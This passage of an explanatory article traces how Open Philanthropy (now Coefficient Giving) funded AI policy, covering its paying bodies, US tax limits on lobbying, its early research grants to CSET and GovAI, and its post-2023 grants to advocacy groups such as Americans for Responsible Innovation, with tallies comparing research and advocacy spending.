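# How Open Philanthropy's AI policy funding moved from research toward direct advocacy

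## Who is the funder, and what policy work may it pay for?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American philanthropic funder and adviser. It directs money to global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and several other causes, and it is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In the early years, most of its AI policy money went to research institutions, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain. After 2023 it also began to pay organisations that lobby for particular laws. US tax law treats research and lobbying very differently, and only some of the legal bodies the funder works through may pay for both.

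### Who supplies the money and who pays it out

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no employees. It relies on research and recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, and Tuna and Moskovitz also cover the staff's running costs.

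The people who choose a grant do not work for the body that pays it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* places the staff who investigate and recommend grants at Coefficient Giving LLC, and most researchers at a nonprofit, Coefficient Giving Research. Neither makes grants. The payment usually comes from one of these:

- the Good Ventures Foundation;
- a donor-advised fund, which is an account inside a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts;
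- Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity that houses funds with several donors;
- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund (until the name change, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund), a social welfare organisation that can pay for lobbying.

"A grant from Open Philanthropy" therefore means a grant that its staff recommended and another body paid. The same few people oversee much of this process. Tuna chairs the board of the LLC, where Moskovitz and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, also sit. The Action Fund's 2024 tax return lists all three as directors, with Tuna as president, and shows no spending on salaries, according to the news organisation ProPublica's database (ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*). Knowing which body paid therefore reveals little about who made the decision, but more about what the recipient may do with the money.

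The new name, which took effect on 18 November 2025, left this arrangement largely in place. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, and that many outsiders thought the two were the same. By the time its name changed, it was also advising other donors. Its internal programmes became funds that outside donors can join. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore still supplied roughly 80% of the money.

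Coefficient Giving used to keep a central database of grants. Each fund now shows its own set of featured grants instead, which matters to anyone tracing the money.

Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025 and reported that he and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, so that any significant return would go to philanthropy. Tuna said the move was meant to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

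### How much goes to AI

The most recent official figures come from a September 2026 post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run over several years, so the figures are not the amounts grantees spent each year.

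The 2026 figure is a forecast. In the March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. But by September the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to the Semafor article *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). If both forecasts hold, AI will receive about half of the organisation's giving in 2026, up from roughly a third in 2025.

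It is unclear how much of this money goes to policy, because the September post describes its totals as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" and doesn't list policy. Fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people for the field, which can include people who go on to work in government. The post also mentions the recent hire of Caleb Watney to lead AI policy work in Washington, but gives no sum for that work.

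Berger's letter puts technical AI safety funding at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, more than a threefold increase. If the letter and the post count technical work in the same way, the remaining funding grew by roughly 60 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million. That remainder includes the security and fieldbuilding grants, and perhaps some policy grants, so it cannot be used to estimate policy spending.

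Policy work is part of the programme. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's centre on philanthropy (PACS), Tuna listed policy safeguards against worst-case risks among the aims of the AI grants and mentioned think tanks as recipients. Forbes India also included policy advocacy "and even lobbying" in the couple's AI giving. The headline totals do not list either separately, so the amounts have to come from individual grants.

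### From research to elections

"AI policy" covers activities that have little in common beyond their subject. Policy research means studying AI and possible rules for it, without asking lawmakers to pass a particular bill. Policy development goes further and works out a proposal. The funder, Coefficient Giving, asks for proposals "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers" in its call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*. The same call has a separate heading for technical AI governance, with examples including model evaluations and cybersecurity, so even the line between technical and policy work is not sharp.

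Public education informs people about AI without asking them to act on a bill. Direct advocacy is any work to persuade lawmakers or the public to support or oppose particular laws. It includes lobbying, which means seeking a particular result in a legislature. Election spending is meant to influence which lawmakers are elected.

This table gives simple examples, and the last three columns show which type of organisation may pay for each under US tax law.

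| Kind of work | Example | Private foundation | 501(c)(3) public charity | 501(c)(4) organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | A study of how well safety tests detect dangerous abilities in AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy development | A detailed plan for a national system to report AI accidents | Yes, short of lobbying | Yes; any lobbying counts towards its limit | Yes |
| Public education | A lecture series on what current AI systems can do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
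| Lobbying | A meeting at which a group asks a senator to vote for an AI bill | No | Within a limit | Yes, without a spending cap |
| Election spending | An advertisement that urges voters to elect a candidate | No | No | Yes, if it is not the main activity |

Policy development can easily become lobbying. A specific proposal counts as specific legislation even if it has no bill number or sponsor. A researcher can normally publish a draft law with a full account of the arguments without lobbying, but if she asks congressional staff to introduce it, she is probably lobbying.

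### What each legal form allows

Good Ventures is a private foundation, a type of charity usually funded by one family or company. Section 4945 of the US Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 per cent tax on money that a foundation spends to influence legislation or a particular election, and a further tax on managers who knowingly approve the spending. In practice, foundations treat the tax as a ban on such spending.

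A foundation may still pay for nonpartisan analysis, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as the analysis sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to act. A foundation may also pay for technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing.

The rule on grants to other charities matters more for AI policy. A foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies. The charity can spend this money on any of its lawful work, including lobbying within its own limit. Under the Treasury regulations, the foundation owes no tax on such a grant as long as it has not earmarked the money for lobbying, even through an oral understanding.

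Grants for a single project follow a stricter rule. If a charity's project will cost $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $180,000, the part of the budget that is not lobbying.

A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organisation that draws on broader support, such as gifts from many donors, who can deduct those gifts from taxable income. It may not support or oppose candidates. It may lobby, but by default only if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, which the statute does not define as a percentage. Most public charities can choose a clearer rule, under section 501(h), by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS calls this rule the expenditure test. It counts only spending, so lobbying by unpaid volunteers does not count toward the limit.

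Take a charity that has made this choice and spends $2 million a year on its charitable work. Its limit comes from a sliding scale:

- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 is $100,000;
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000 is $75,000;
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000 is $50,000;
- 5 per cent of the remaining $500,000 is $25,000.

The limit is $250,000, or one eighth of the charity's spending. At most a quarter of that, $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press lawmakers about a bill. A charity that makes no such appeals may spend the full $250,000 on direct contact with lawmakers.

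Section 4911 of the Code sets these rates in fixed dollar amounts, without adjusting for inflation, and caps the total at $1 million however large the charity is. The limit reaches that cap for a charity that spends $17 million a year, so one that spends $100 million may devote only 1 per cent of its budget to lobbying. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than half, generally measured over four years.

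A 501(c)(4) organisation has no such cap. It may lobby as its main activity, if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose, and it may spend some money on elections, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Some AI policy groups have both a charity and a 501(c)(4) organisation for this reason.

For Tuna and Moskovitz, the difference affects which money can pay for lobbying, as well as their tax deduction. Forbes India estimated that Good Ventures held about $10 billion and that Moskovitz's personal fortune was another $11 billion. Lobbying money has to come from outside the foundation. Money already in Good Ventures cannot pay for lobbying through the Action Fund, because a foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) organisation must restrict the gift to charitable purposes and make sure the recipient complies.

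The Action Fund had this freedom long before the funder turned to AI advocacy. Its tax returns begin in 2016, when it received $55.2 million in contributions. ProPublica lists its expenses as $89.3 million in 2021, $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024. These totals cover every cause, including AI, so they don't show whether the fund moved toward or away from AI advocacy.

### Why a grant's label is not enough

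A grant listing usually gives the recipient, the amount and a short title such as "general support", which isn't enough to determine how much lobbying the grant paid for. Suppose Good Ventures makes a general support grant of $1 million, half of the charity's budget, to the charity in the example above, and the charity spends its full $250,000 on lobbying that year. One could attribute half of the lobbying, $125,000, to Good Ventures. One could also attribute all of it to the other donors, or all of it to Good Ventures, since the charity might have done none without the grant.

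A grant titled as research can increase a charity's lobbying even when the money is spent on research, as promised. If a charity had planned to spend $300,000 of its own money on research and then receives a research grant of that size, it can spend its own money on lobbying instead, up to its legal limit. Conversely, an Action Fund grant may pay for ordinary research, because 501(c)(4) organisations may do research too.

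The law also defines lobbying more narrowly than most people define advocacy. A charity can press a federal agency to tighten a rule, or buy advertisements about the dangers of AI that mention no bill, without reporting either as lobbying. The tax rules also exempt a nonpartisan analysis that concludes in favour of a bill, though it is advocacy in the ordinary sense.

The funder's written description of a grant, together with the name of the body that paid, is better evidence than the grant's title. Charities also report their lobbying expenses to the IRS each year on Schedule C of their tax return, but the schedule doesn't show which donors funded that lobbying.

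## Why did it fund research institutions first?

Open Philanthropy made its first grant related to AI policy in 2015, when its staff thought it was too early to regulate AI. They did not know which laws would make advanced AI safer, and few people were qualified to find out. Until 2022 the programme therefore paid mostly for research, for advice to officials and for training people who might later work on AI policy. The Action Fund could have paid for lobbying, so tax law was not the obstacle.

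### Why regulation looked premature

Open Philanthropy first set out its reasoning in a short 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that nobody yet understood the risks or the policy options well, and that "advocating for regulation would be premature". The field was tiny. Two of the few organisations in it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

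Staff also considered whether research might lead to bad regulation, and guessed that it would make bad regulation less likely. Governments might regulate AI whether or not philanthropists took an interest, they reasoned, and careful study would improve any rules or show that none were needed yet. They thought technical safety research was especially unlikely to lead to bad regulation, because lawmakers might see less need to step in if computer scientists appeared to take the risks seriously. The investigation included no evidence from other technologies to support these views.

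Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained the worry about regulation more fully in a May 2016 essay, also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. But he thought that the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did considerable good, so regulating them would slow useful work and might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid to think about the misuse of AI would want attention for their subject, and that this attention could lead to hasty laws. He thought alarming press coverage might also make AI researchers hostile to any discussion of the risks.

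Karnofsky supported policy research partly because he thought press coverage of AI, some of it exaggerated, had already made premature regulation a real danger. He wanted institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should act, even if they ended up arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future.

It was hard to find people to work on the risks of advanced AI. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as the programme officer for AI, Daniel Dewey (2017) described the strategy as field-building. He thought transformative AI was much more likely to go well if it arrived after a profession had formed, with members who had criticised one another's work for years, than if it arrived by surprise when hardly anyone had spent a career thinking about it. Field-building also had a practical advantage, because a funder can track whether a field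 is growing but can't run repeated experiments on the long-term future.

Dewey knew where to start in technical safety, because university departments already had professors and students with the right skills. Policy had no equivalent departments, and it needed people who understood geopolitics and the history of technology as well as machine learning. Dewey admitted that "we're not really sure how to build this field" and called the policy grants of the time scattered and experimental.

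### The grants to Oxford and Georgetown

One of the first grants went to UCLA's law school in May 2017. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* gives the amount as $1.5 million, for a fellowship, research and meetings. The programme's main recipients were in Oxford and Washington. This table lists the main grants to CSET, to GovAI and to the Oxford research that GovAI grew out of.

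| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Yale, for Allan Dafoe's research | $299,320 |
| 2018 | Oxford, for Dafoe's research | $429,770 |
| July 2018 | FHI, partly for AI governance | $12,250,810 |
| January 2019 | CSET, over five years | $55,000,000 |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 |
| August 2021 | CSET, over three years | $38,920,000 |
| December 2021 | GovAI, over two years | $2,537,600 |
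| 2022 | GovAI, two small grants | $69,732 |

GovAI's funding began with support for one political scientist, Allan Dafoe. According to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, the 2017 money paid for two research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and relocation costs for a period at FHI. In 2018, Open Philanthropy supported his research in Oxford directly.

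FHI's own award was far larger, but it covered several subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes up to £13.4 million over three years, some of it conditional on successful hiring, for work on AI, biosecurity and broad questions of strategy for humanity. The largest parts were for an education and training programme, and for recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program, which later became GovAI. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's work on the subject, estimated that less than 35 per cent of the award supported AI governance, which would put the AI policy part below $4.3 million.

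The early grants that named GovAI were modest. In 2020 Open Philanthropy paid for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. The December 2021 grant was for governance research and a "talent pipeline" to bring newcomers into the field, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building*. In 2022 Open Philanthropy paid for a research assistant and a workshop on strategy for compute, the processing power AI systems need. GovAI's multi-million-dollar general support grants began only in 2023.

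*Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on 28 February 2019 as a new organisation led by Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence services' research agency. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET was to give the government and major media outlets nonpartisan technical analysis and advice, at first mainly on AI and security. It planned to track technology in other countries, write reports and briefings with practical policy options, and prepare people for policy jobs.

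Open Philanthropy expected officials to face demands for action more often as AI improved. It could not predict which decisions would matter, so it wanted good advice to be available for all of them. It also thought that national security officials focused too much on staying ahead of other countries. A country that wins a technological race can still suffer an accident, and the race may make one more likely.

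Open Philanthropy renewed the funding twice, adding $8 million in January 2021 and, as Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records, a further $38.9 million that August. The three grants total $101.9 million. CSET gave a slightly higher figure for the last increase, $42 million, and also put the total for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

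CSET received 86 per cent of the money in the table and an even higher share of the money meant for AI policy, since much of FHI's award went to other subjects. The early preference for research therefore largely meant funding one Washington think tank that wrote for officials. Its work was closer to government than academic research usually is, but did not include campaigning for a bill.

### What the programme was for

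By late 2020 Open Philanthropy had made 37 grants at least partly in the hope of affecting AI governance. Muehlhauser used the term for the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. It covered companies as well as governments. His programme aimed to support both research on good governance and "practice and influence", meaning work to get good ideas adopted.

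The programme concentrated on transformative AI, which Muehlhauser defined as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not be more intelligent than people. A few narrow systems could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and they accidentally caused a large nuclear war. Muehlhauser thought this unlikely, but the possibility explains why the programme was willing to fund work on security and on present-day technology.

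The grants fell into four groups:

- research on how AI may develop and on which policy goals would help, for example at GovAI;
- research and advocacy for goals that staff already considered beneficial, such as better ways to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning strong grounds for trusting them;
- field-building, such as scholarships and advice on careers in AI policy;
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example from CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank.

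Many grants served more than one of these purposes. GovAI, for instance, did research and trained researchers. Open Philanthropy kept paying for training. Its *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* records $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and Georgetown received a similar sum in 2022.

Muehlhauser estimated that 22 of the 37 grants each put more than 90 per cent of their money toward AI governance. Open Philanthropy made 17 of the grants in 2020 and only two in 2019, though one of those two was the $55 million for CSET. He warned that spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time staff had and which opportunities they found. The recipients were mostly universities, think tanks and individual researchers. One was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also campaigns, but none was founded to lobby for AI laws.

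### The Nunn-Lugar example

Muehlhauser opened with a case in which foundations had paid for research that led to a law. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the problem, and Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report on who would control the weapons. Shortly before they published it, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

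Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three to four weeks. They introduced a bill the same year. The resulting programme gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific help to secure or dismantle their weapons. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

The example is good evidence that a foundation can help bring about an important law, but weaker evidence for funding research alone. The foundation's president arranged the briefing, and Carter stayed afterward to draft the bill with Senate staff, so the work went well beyond policy research. The senators and their staff were also already working on a similar plan, so it is hard to say how much the report added. Muehlhauser claimed only that technology governance had a large effect in this case, not that AI resembled stray warheads or that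 arms control for AI was urgent.

The case also differs from AI policy in how clear it was what to lobby for. Few people could doubt that securing stray warheads would be good, while Muehlhauser thought it was hard to find AI policy goals that one could be so confident about.

### Sign uncertainty

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, rather than doubt about whether the goal can be reached. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It might, but it might also shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development was just as hard to judge. It might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth, but it would leave less time to make the technology safe.

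He used a simple calculation to show why this matters to a funder. Take a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value, the average result if one could make the same grant many times, is:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units

That is one unit for every $25,000. Now take a second grant of the same size. It has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of nothing:

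0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first. Each unit now costs $50,000.

One can extend the example, purely as an illustration, by asking how likely success must become to make up for the danger. If the chance of harm stays at 20%, the chance of benefit has to rise to 60%:

0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = 40 units

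So a 20% chance of harm cancels out 20 percentage points of success. This condition is hard to meet in work on legislation, since most bills never become law. The result also depends on the harm and benefit being equally large. If the second grant's potential harm were 200 units instead of 100, the grant's expected value would be zero.

Open Philanthropy's approach, which it called hits-based giving, accepted that many grants would fail as long as a few succeeded on a large scale. This tolerance had limits because a harmful grant, besides wasting money, cancels part of what other grants achieve.

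Muehlhauser presented this as normal cost-benefit analysis. A grant that might do harm can still have positive expected value, and a funder with nothing better to pay for should make it. But Open Philanthropy wanted a minimum benefit for each dollar, and uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm could push it below that minimum. Open Philanthropy had not yet set the minimum for grants aimed at the long-term future. Muehlhauser wrote that he met this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, including technical safety research.

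This is an argument against lobbying in particular. A group that lobbies for a law has to assume that the law would help, while a researcher can study it and conclude that it would be a mistake. If the lobbying succeeds, the law may also be difficult to repeal.

### What the argument leaves out

Open Philanthropy knew that research could also do harm. When it approved the $55 million for CSET, it worried that the new think tank might draw officials' attention to AI and so bring on premature regulation. It went ahead because it believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It accepted some risk that its largest early policy grant would do more harm than good. Its judgement of the people involved mattered at least as much as whether they did research or advocacy.

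Delay can also reduce a grant's value. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a study could show beforehand whether the second grant's goal would do harm. The funder would drop the goal in the harmful cases, and the grant's expected value would rise from 20 units to 40, before the cost of the study. But if waiting for the study halved the benefit of success, perhaps because companies had become harder to regulate, the expected value would fall to 0.4 × 50, or 20 units. That is no more than the funder would get by acting at once.

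Real studies are less reliable than this one. If the study detected the harm only half the time, a 10% chance of harm would remain, and the value of waiting would be 30 units even if the study caused no delay. If a delay then removed more than a quarter of the benefit, acting immediately would be better.

In 2016 the funder had reason to think that waiting would do little harm. Karnofsky believed that existing AI systems posed few risks and that transformative AI might still be more than a century away. But he also estimated a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2036, so the case for waiting would weaken as AI advanced and the lack of a law could do more harm. Early research also carried a risk, identified in the 2015 investigation, that others might do the most important work later, when the dangers of AI were clearer, and make the early studies redundant.

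Research did not soon remove the doubt either. In October and November 2022, five years after the first grant for Dafoe's work, Open Philanthropy was still commissioning research into which goals it should pursue. For the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 replied. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. In the introduction, they still described limited "strategic clarity", meaning knowledge of what to aim for, as a key bottleneck for the field. This judgement came from inside the field and does not measure how much the earlier grants had taught anyone, but it suggests that a funder that waited for research to settle which goals to pursue could have waited a long time.

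Some of these questions may be impossible to study in advance. For example, whether strict rules would drive AI companies abroad depends on how the companies and other governments respond, and they may not know themselves until the rules exist. In such cases, policymakers could learn more from a limited law than from another report.

Under the 2020 account, Open Philanthropy did not have to wait for certainty before funding advocacy. The second group of grants in that account included advocacy for goals that staff had "come to think" would improve the outcome. In 2015 the funder had already listed advocacy against the misuse of AI as a subject for further investigation. But in 2020 Muehlhauser said he could not yet give a fixed list of goals because staff were still changing their minds. The later move to advocacy was therefore consistent with the funder's earlier principles, and staff could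 make it as soon as they judged that particular laws would do more good than harm.

Still, "advocacy" did not yet mean much in practice. Muehlhauser's examples were two publications the funder had supported on high assurance in AI systems, and he named no bill it wanted passed.

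## What did it begin to fund after 2023, and how much money moved?

Open Philanthropy began to pay 501(c)(4) organisations for AI policy work in 2023. Its largest known grant of this kind was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in 2024. Published records from 2023 to 2025 show about $3.3 million in AI policy grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, or $8.1 million including every other grant whose description mentions advocacy. They also show at least $32 million for AI policy research. Open Philanthropy therefore added advocacy to its research programme rather than replacing it.

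The totals stop at 2025, before the large increase in AI giving that the funder expects for 2026. Coefficient Giving no longer keeps a central grants database, and the Action Fund's published tax returns end with 2024.

### The new advocacy grants

This table shows AI policy grants to 501(c)(4) organisations and grants to other nonprofits for advocacy or closely related work. Some of Open Philanthropy's grant listings are undated, so "about 2025" is an estimate based on the grants published alongside them.

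| Date | Recipient | Amount | Legal form | Stated purpose | Paying body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | IFP Action | $341,660 | 501(c)(4) | AI policy | Action Fund |
| 2023 | IFP Action | $1,200,000 | 501(c)(4) | Development and research on various public policies | Action Fund |
| 2023 | Federation of American Scientists | $400,000 | 501(c)(3) | Policy change to address advances in AI | Action Fund |
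| 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | 501(c)(4) | General support | Action Fund |
| 2024 or 2025 | Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | Nonprofit, type not stated | General support | Not stated |
| About 2025 | Global Shield | $2,320,000 | Nonprofit, type not stated | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks | Not stated |
| About 2025 | Good Ancestors | $580,236 over two years | Australian nonprofit | Advocacy for policies in Australia | Not stated |
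| About 2025 | Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 | 501(c)(3) | General support, as a final grant | Not stated |

ARI is the clearest example of the new kind of grantee. Open Philanthropy describes it as a "nonprofit advocacy organization focused on artificial intelligence". ARI is a 501(c)(4) organisation and the grant was for general support, so it could spend all of the money on lobbying.

The ARI grant is easy to count twice because it appears as $3,000,000 on Open Philanthropy's website and as $2,948,728 in the Action Fund's tax return. The grant database Kindora lists the second figure under 2025, while Grantable, a similar database, lists it under 2024. Both entries come from the same return, which covers the year ending in December 2024, so 2024 is correct.

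The difference of $51,272 is probably due to accounting. The Action Fund seems to record multi-year grants at slightly less than their full value and add the rest later. In 2023 it reported a grant of $2,977,361 to California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, and in 2024 it reported another $22,639, for a total of exactly $3,000,000. Its entries for another housing group, Open New York, add up to exactly $2,000,000.

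IFP Action is the 501(c)(4) affiliate of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy. Only the smaller of its two grants mentions AI. Some of the $1.2 million for "various public policies" may also have paid for AI work, but the return doesn't break that amount down by subject.

The Federation of American Scientists, a charity, received its money from the Action Fund, which may earmark grants for lobbying. This makes some lobbying possible, but doesn't show that any took place.

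Global Shield and Good Ancestors work on global catastrophic risks, which usually include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Open Philanthropy listed the grants to both groups under AI, so the table includes them in full, although some of the money may have gone to other risks. The new advocacy also extended beyond the United States, with two grants to Good Ancestors to advocate for Australian policies against catastrophic risks.

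The Center for AI Safety's grant is weak evidence of a move toward advocacy. Its description lists research and field-building before advocacy, and it was an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations as Open Philanthropy ended its support.

The Center for Responsible Innovation is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy describes its work as "AI-related issue promotion", policy research and development, and education. Issue promotion can mean advocacy, but it can also mean public education that takes no position on a bill. The center's name resembles ARI's, and its grant was for the same sum over the same period, but Open Philanthropy mentions no connection between them.

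Three other groups that campaign for AI laws are missing from these records:

- Encode, which began as a youth movement;
- the Secure AI Project, which works mainly on state laws;
- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate body from the charity that received the exit grant.

None of them appears among the 29 grants the Action Fund itemised for 2024, the 21 that Kindora shows for 2023, or the 25 AI grants at the top of Open Philanthropy's list in November 2025. They could have received a small grant in 2023, an unpublished one, or a more recent one.

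### The research grants of the same years

The next table shows the main grants for AI policy research since 2023. It leaves out grants below $400,000, which slightly favours advocacy in the comparison. None of the recipients is a 501(c)(4) organisation.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Paying body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | RAND Corporation | $5,000,000 | Several initiatives chosen by its president | Not stated |
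| 2024 | GovAI's US organisation | $400,000 | General support | Action Fund |
| 2024 or 2025 | Tony Blair Institute | $636,000 over two years | Papers, meetings and briefings on AI governance | Not stated |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support | Not stated |
| April 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 over two years | General support | Good Ventures |
| About 2025 | University of Oxford | $5,423,018 | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | Not stated |
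| About 2025 | RAND Corporation | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Not stated |

The largest grant went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies AI standards, compute and international governance. This grant followed an earlier one in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). IAPS received about $5.8 million a year, almost four times as much as ARI received over a period of the same length.

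The RAND gifts continued an older relationship. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been the first head of CSET, and Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend both gifts. Open Philanthropy says he spread the first across several initiatives and gave all of the second to RAND's centre for technology and security policy.

These records contain no new CSET grant, and CSET's own total for 2019 to 2025 roughly matches its three known grants, so there is no sign of a large fourth one. But the three-year, $38.9 million grant from August 2021 was still running when Open Philanthropy began to fund advocacy. Spread evenly, it came to about $13 million a year, more than eight times the yearly value of the ARI grant.

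Other grants supported work that is useful to policymakers but isn't mainly policy research, so the table excludes them. MIT received $3.6 million to study trends in AI and their effects, and the research group Epoch AI received $4.1 million in general support. GovAI received another $441,613 for field-building, and Training for Good received $461,069 for its running costs and a fellowship in European technology policy. SeedAI received $1.6 million in general support, which is too broad a description to classify the grant as research or advocacy.

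### Two ways to count advocacy

The narrow count includes only grants to 501(c)(4) organisations that were clearly for AI policy. These are the smaller IFP Action grant and the ARI grant:

$341,660 + $3,000,000 = $3,341,660

The broad count adds every other AI grant whose title or description mentions advocacy. These went to Global Shield, Good Ancestors and the Center for AI Safety:

$3,341,660 + $2,320,000 + $580,236 + $1,866,559 = $8,108,455

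The research grants in the table above total $31,964,306. In the comparison by period, grants with uncertain dates count toward 2025, except for RAND's first gift, which counts toward 2024.

| Period | Advocacy, narrow count | Advocacy, broad count | Research | Research for each dollar of advocacy, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | $3,341,660 | $3,341,660 | $5,400,000 | $1.62 |
| 2025 | None found | $4,766,795 | $26,564,306 | $5.57 |
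| Whole period | $3,341,660 | $8,108,455 | $31,964,306 | $3.94 |

On the narrow count, Open Philanthropy awarded about $9.57 for research for every dollar of advocacy over the whole period.

The comparison between periods, which appears to show that the funder moved toward research in 2025, is much less reliable than the totals because the records for the two periods have different gaps. For 2023 and 2024, the research figure omits GovAI's first large general support grants and the April 2024 grant to IAPS. For 2025, there is no published Action Fund return, where a new grant to a 501(c)(4) organisation would most likely appear. ARI was also still receiving money from its two-year grant in 2025.

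CSET makes a large difference to the earlier period. Twenty of the 36 months of its last grant fell between January 2023 and August 2024. If CSET spent the money evenly, its share for those months was:

$38,920,000 × 20 ÷ 36 = about $21.6 million

Adding this sum to the $5.4 million in new research grants gives $27 million for research, about eight times the amount for advocacy. That total mixes money spent with money newly awarded, so it doesn't belong in the table. But it shows that research institutions had far more of the funder's money to spend than advocacy groups did, even in the years when the new awards were closest in size.

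The result also depends on which grants count as advocacy. Adding the Center for Responsible Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists raises the broad count to $11,508,455, almost exactly the size of the single grant to IAPS. Adding the $1.2 million that IFP Action received for various policies raises it to $12.7 million. Research still received about two and a half times as much. If Global Shield is a 501(c)(4) organisation, the narrow count rises to $5.7 million.

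Before 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees included no organisation founded to lobby for AI laws. By 2024, it was giving one such group $1.5 million a year. Whether research funding fell is less clear. The main research grants from 2017 to 2022 totalled about $118 million, although much of the Oxford money was for other subjects. Research grants from 2023 to 2025 came to at least $32 million, but that period covers only three years. The funder made no new award on the scale of CSET's, but kept making research grants of several million dollars each.

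### How much of the Action Fund's money went to AI

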